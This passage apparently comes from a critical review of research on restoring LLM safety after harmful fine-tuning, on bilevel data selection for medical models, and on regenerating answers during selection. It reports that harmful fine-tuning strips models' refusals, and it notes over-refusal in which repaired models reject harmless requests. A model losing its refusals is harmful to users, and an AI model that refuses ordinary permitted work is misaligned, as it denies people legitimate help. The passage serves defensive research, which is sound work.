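| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. It worked even when the harmful data included the same question about security checks, paired with a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0%, but this took ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

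The models also kept the skills they had gained from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.3% on writing database queries after training on a mix of query and harmful examples, and 97.1% after the repair. One competing method, STAR-DSS, also brought Llama 2 back to 0% after database fine-tuning, but it took 2.45 GPU-hours instead of 0.02.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang, He and colleagues explain these results by the shape of the gradient. For a single weight matrix in the model, the gradient of the loss on one refusal is also a matrix, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts:

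$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0.$$

Each part changes the weight matrix in one direction, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. The share of the gradient's squared size in the first $k$ parts is

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

With $k = 20$, the share was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the four open models, although the matrices have thousands of directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions from the chosen refusal overlapped with those from the average gradient of all 256 refusals by 0.85 for Llama 2 and 0.94 for Qwen. On this account, every refusal pushes the model in nearly the same few directions, roughly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning, so one refusal provides almost the same correction as 256.

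Part of this pattern would appear for any short text. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so a 50-token example gives a gradient with at most 50 directions, whether it is a refusal or a database query. The overlap also rises automatically with the number of directions that the 256 refusals cover. If they covered half of the space, even random directions would have an overlap of about 0.5. Repeating both measurements with harmless examples would show how much of the pattern is specific to refusals.

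In a more persuasive experiment, Zhang, He and colleagues changed damaged models along only the first few directions of the refusal's gradient. Between 20 and 50 directions were enough to restore nearly all of the original refusals.

They also prove that the number of training steps needed for the repair depends on how many directions have substantial curvature, not on the number of parameters. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten passes. But the theorem is about the loss on the repair sample, so it helps explain how a huge model can learn one refusal so quickly, not why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests.

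### Did the choice of example matter?

Almost any refusal example removed most of the damage. Zhang, He and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning and tried repairing it separately with one example from each of 11 harm categories. A refusal about illegal activity brought the rate down to 0.6%, and one about malware brought it down to 16.4%, with an average of 7.4% across the categories. Three general examples, not specific to any category, gave rates between 0.0% and 0.3%.

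The choice therefore made a difference of several percentage points on average, but finding a good example may not require optimisation. One of the three general examples is the question "How can I cause damage?" followed by a refusal, which a developer could easily write by hand.

The same search on other datasets gave an odder result. From 10,000 samples of Anthropic's HH data, it chose one in which the user says "Tell me something bad" and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. This is barely a refusal, yet training on it brought both Llama models down to 0%. For Mistral (19.6%) and Qwen (11.7%), it was the least effective of the seven examples compared. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that a refusal works because of its meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama results. Perhaps harmful fine-tuning had mainly taught the Llama models to start answering straight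 away, and any example with a different opening could undo that.

Checking how well the two-level search works here would be easy. At 0.02 GPU-hours per repair, trying all 256 candidates on Llama 2 would take about five GPU-hours, plus the time to test each repaired model. This would give the exact ranking that the search is meant to approximate, which is almost never feasible to compute in data selection.

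### Needless refusals

A model trained repeatedly on one refusal might refuse too often, and the experiments did not test for this directly. Zhang, He and colleagues measured usefulness with database queries, school mathematics, chat summaries, general knowledge and open-ended conversation. Few of these prompts look dangerous, so the tests could easily miss over-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the repair can go too far. All three repaired models in the table complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals did. This is welcome, particularly for Mistral, but it means the repair did more than restore the original behaviour. When Zhang, He and colleagues applied the correction directly along its main directions, a strength slightly above normal made the model reject harmless requests, and its task performance fell quickly. Task performance also fell as they added more safety examples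 to the ordinary repair. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes the same problem when developers mix too many safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

### Selecting medical advice

Medical data contains unsafe answers that nobody added deliberately. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the safety of about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a health website. Only 27.7% received one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale. In one exchange, a parent reports that a ten-year-old with an ear infection is sweaty and cold, with a temperature of 93.8°F (34.3°C). The doctor replies that a low temperature is generally harmless.

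GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of the answers to be safer. Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these, which became the trusted set. The pool contained the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 original answers with high risk scores. Every selection method kept 80% of the pool, which again was exactly the share of good samples.

Their method, S-BDS, is the memory-saving version of SEAL with an extra term in the outer objective:

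$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is sample $i$'s share of the total weight. This is the negative of the entropy, and it is lowest when every sample has the same weight. Shi and colleagues added it to counter the collapse onto a few samples described earlier. The gradient for a sample's weight shrinks along with the weight, so a sample that loses weight early may stay near the bottom whatever happens later. On the mixture of SlimOrca and red-teaming data, SEAL gave 42% of the weight to the top 5% of samples, and the entropy term reduced this to 13%.

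The term does not change what the method is looking for. If we hold the model fixed, the best weights are

$$p_i \propto e^{-\gamma \ell_i / \lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ is the penalty strength and $\ell_i$ is the sample's loss. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more equal but leaves their order the same, with the lowest loss first. With the settings in the experiments ($\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma$ at most 0.06), a sample with a loss of 1 would get only 13% more weight than one with a loss of 3. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from a more reliable search, and S-BDS still can't tell a difficult sample from a harmful one.

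The table shows the results of fine-tuning on the selected data. "Medical" is the score on HealthBench, where GPT-4 grades answers against criteria written by physicians. "Safe" is the share of 466 patient questions that the model answered safely, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, medical | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Qwen3 8B, medical | Qwen3 8B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 15.1% | 57.3% | 30.8% | 79.8% |
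| Random 80% | 14.6% | 62.9% | 31.2% | 81.8% |
| DSIR | 17.0% | 62.7% | 32.4% | 81.3% |
| LESS | 16.5% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 82.0% |
| SEAL | 18.9% | 64.7% | 31.3% | 82.6% |
| S-BDS | 19.0% | 69.3% | 31.8% | 85.6% |

S-BDS was the safest method for both models and had little effect on medical skill compared with SEAL. But dropping 20% of the pool at random raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, more than S-BDS gained over SEAL, even though a random subset contains the same proportion of risky answers. The cause could be shorter training, as with SEAL's 20% selections, or ordinary variation between runs, since Shi and colleagues used a single random seed. Running several seeds, with the same number of training steps for every method, would help separate these effects.

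They also plotted SEAL's weights on the medical data but reported SEAL's concentration figures only for the SlimOrca mixture, so it is hard to judge how much the entropy term changed the medical selection. Without scores for the models before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the selected data preserved their safety or only limited the damage.

The final recipe combined the trusted set, the selected samples and 50,000 unscreened exchanges. As the share of safer data in training rose from 0% to 100%, the safe rate rose from 38.0% to 74.7% for Llama and from 69.7% to 86.3% for Qwen. Medical scores were highest at an equal mixture but varied by less than 1.5 points across mixtures, so the gain in safety came with very little loss of medical skill. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from selection, because the safer data included 25,000 answers that clinicians had reviewed. Training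 on those answers alone would have been an informative comparison.

The safety scores look fairly reliable. Clinicians reviewed 480 of the answers without knowing which model had written them, and agreed with GPT-4 on 88.8%. A refusal counts as safe on this test, but most of the answers rated safe gave cautious general advice and few were refusals, so the models were not becoming safer simply by declining to answer.

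### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

Removing an unsafe sample also discards its question, which could still be useful. MetaAPO avoids this for preference pairs by generating new responses. Xiao and colleagues similarly extended two-level selection so that the model writes new answers to some of the questions during training.

The method picks 5% or 10% of the questions. Every 500 steps, the current model writes one or more new answers to each, and training uses these in place of the original answer. Learned weights still determine how much each question counts. The best-performing version regenerates answers only for the questions with the lowest current weights.

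Each new answer also needs a weight, and solving the two-level problem again after every rewrite would take too long. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat each answer as a separate objective and prove that, under separability, this leads to the same best models as two-level selection. They then derive a simple formula for the weight of answer $g$ to question $i$:

$$\lambda_{i,g} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x_i)}{\sum_{g'} \pi_\theta(y_{g'} \mid x_i)}.$$

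An answer gets more weight if the current model assigns it a higher probability. Since the model is also learning from the trusted set, the more probable answers should be those that agree with the trusted data. But a long answer is almost always less probable than a short one, so the formula also favours short answers.

The algorithm uses a different weight, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x_i) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_g \mid x_i)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer. Xiao and colleagues say the two weights are proportional, but this is true only if the old model gave every answer the same probability. If it generated two answers with log-probabilities of $-20$ and $-22$, then before any further training the formula would give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while both ratios would be 1. The ratio may well be the better choice, because it measures how much further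 training has raised an answer's probability and doesn't penalise length in the same way.

The safety experiments used Llama 3 8B and the same kind of mixture as the SEAL experiments. The table shows the loss on held-out trusted data, first with safe SlimOrca samples as the trusted set and then with the HH preference data.

| Method | Safe SlimOrca | HH |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.92 | 0.74 |
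| Equal mixing with trusted data | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Two-level selection | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| New answers for 10% of questions | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| New answers for the lowest-weighted 10% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The improvements over ordinary two-level selection are small for SlimOrca and larger for HH, and both exceed the variation across four runs. All of these results used one new answer per question, which the formula always gives a weight of 1, so the gains come from replacing answers, not from choosing the best of several. In a separate experiment on general instruction data, five answers per question lowered the held-out loss only from 0.78 to 0.76, and training took 30.5 hours instead of 13.8. Ordinary two-level selection took 11.8 hours.

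Xiao and colleagues also report that the loss on the selected training data fell from 1.25 to 1.02 with the SlimOrca trusted set, and interpret this as better data quality. Their description suggests that this data includes the new answers. If so, we would expect a lower loss even if quality had not improved, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to someone else's.

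None of these figures measures how the trained model responds to harmful requests. Measuring this would be especially useful because the model supplies its own training data. If fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, it may write harmful answers to the red-teaming questions and then train on them.
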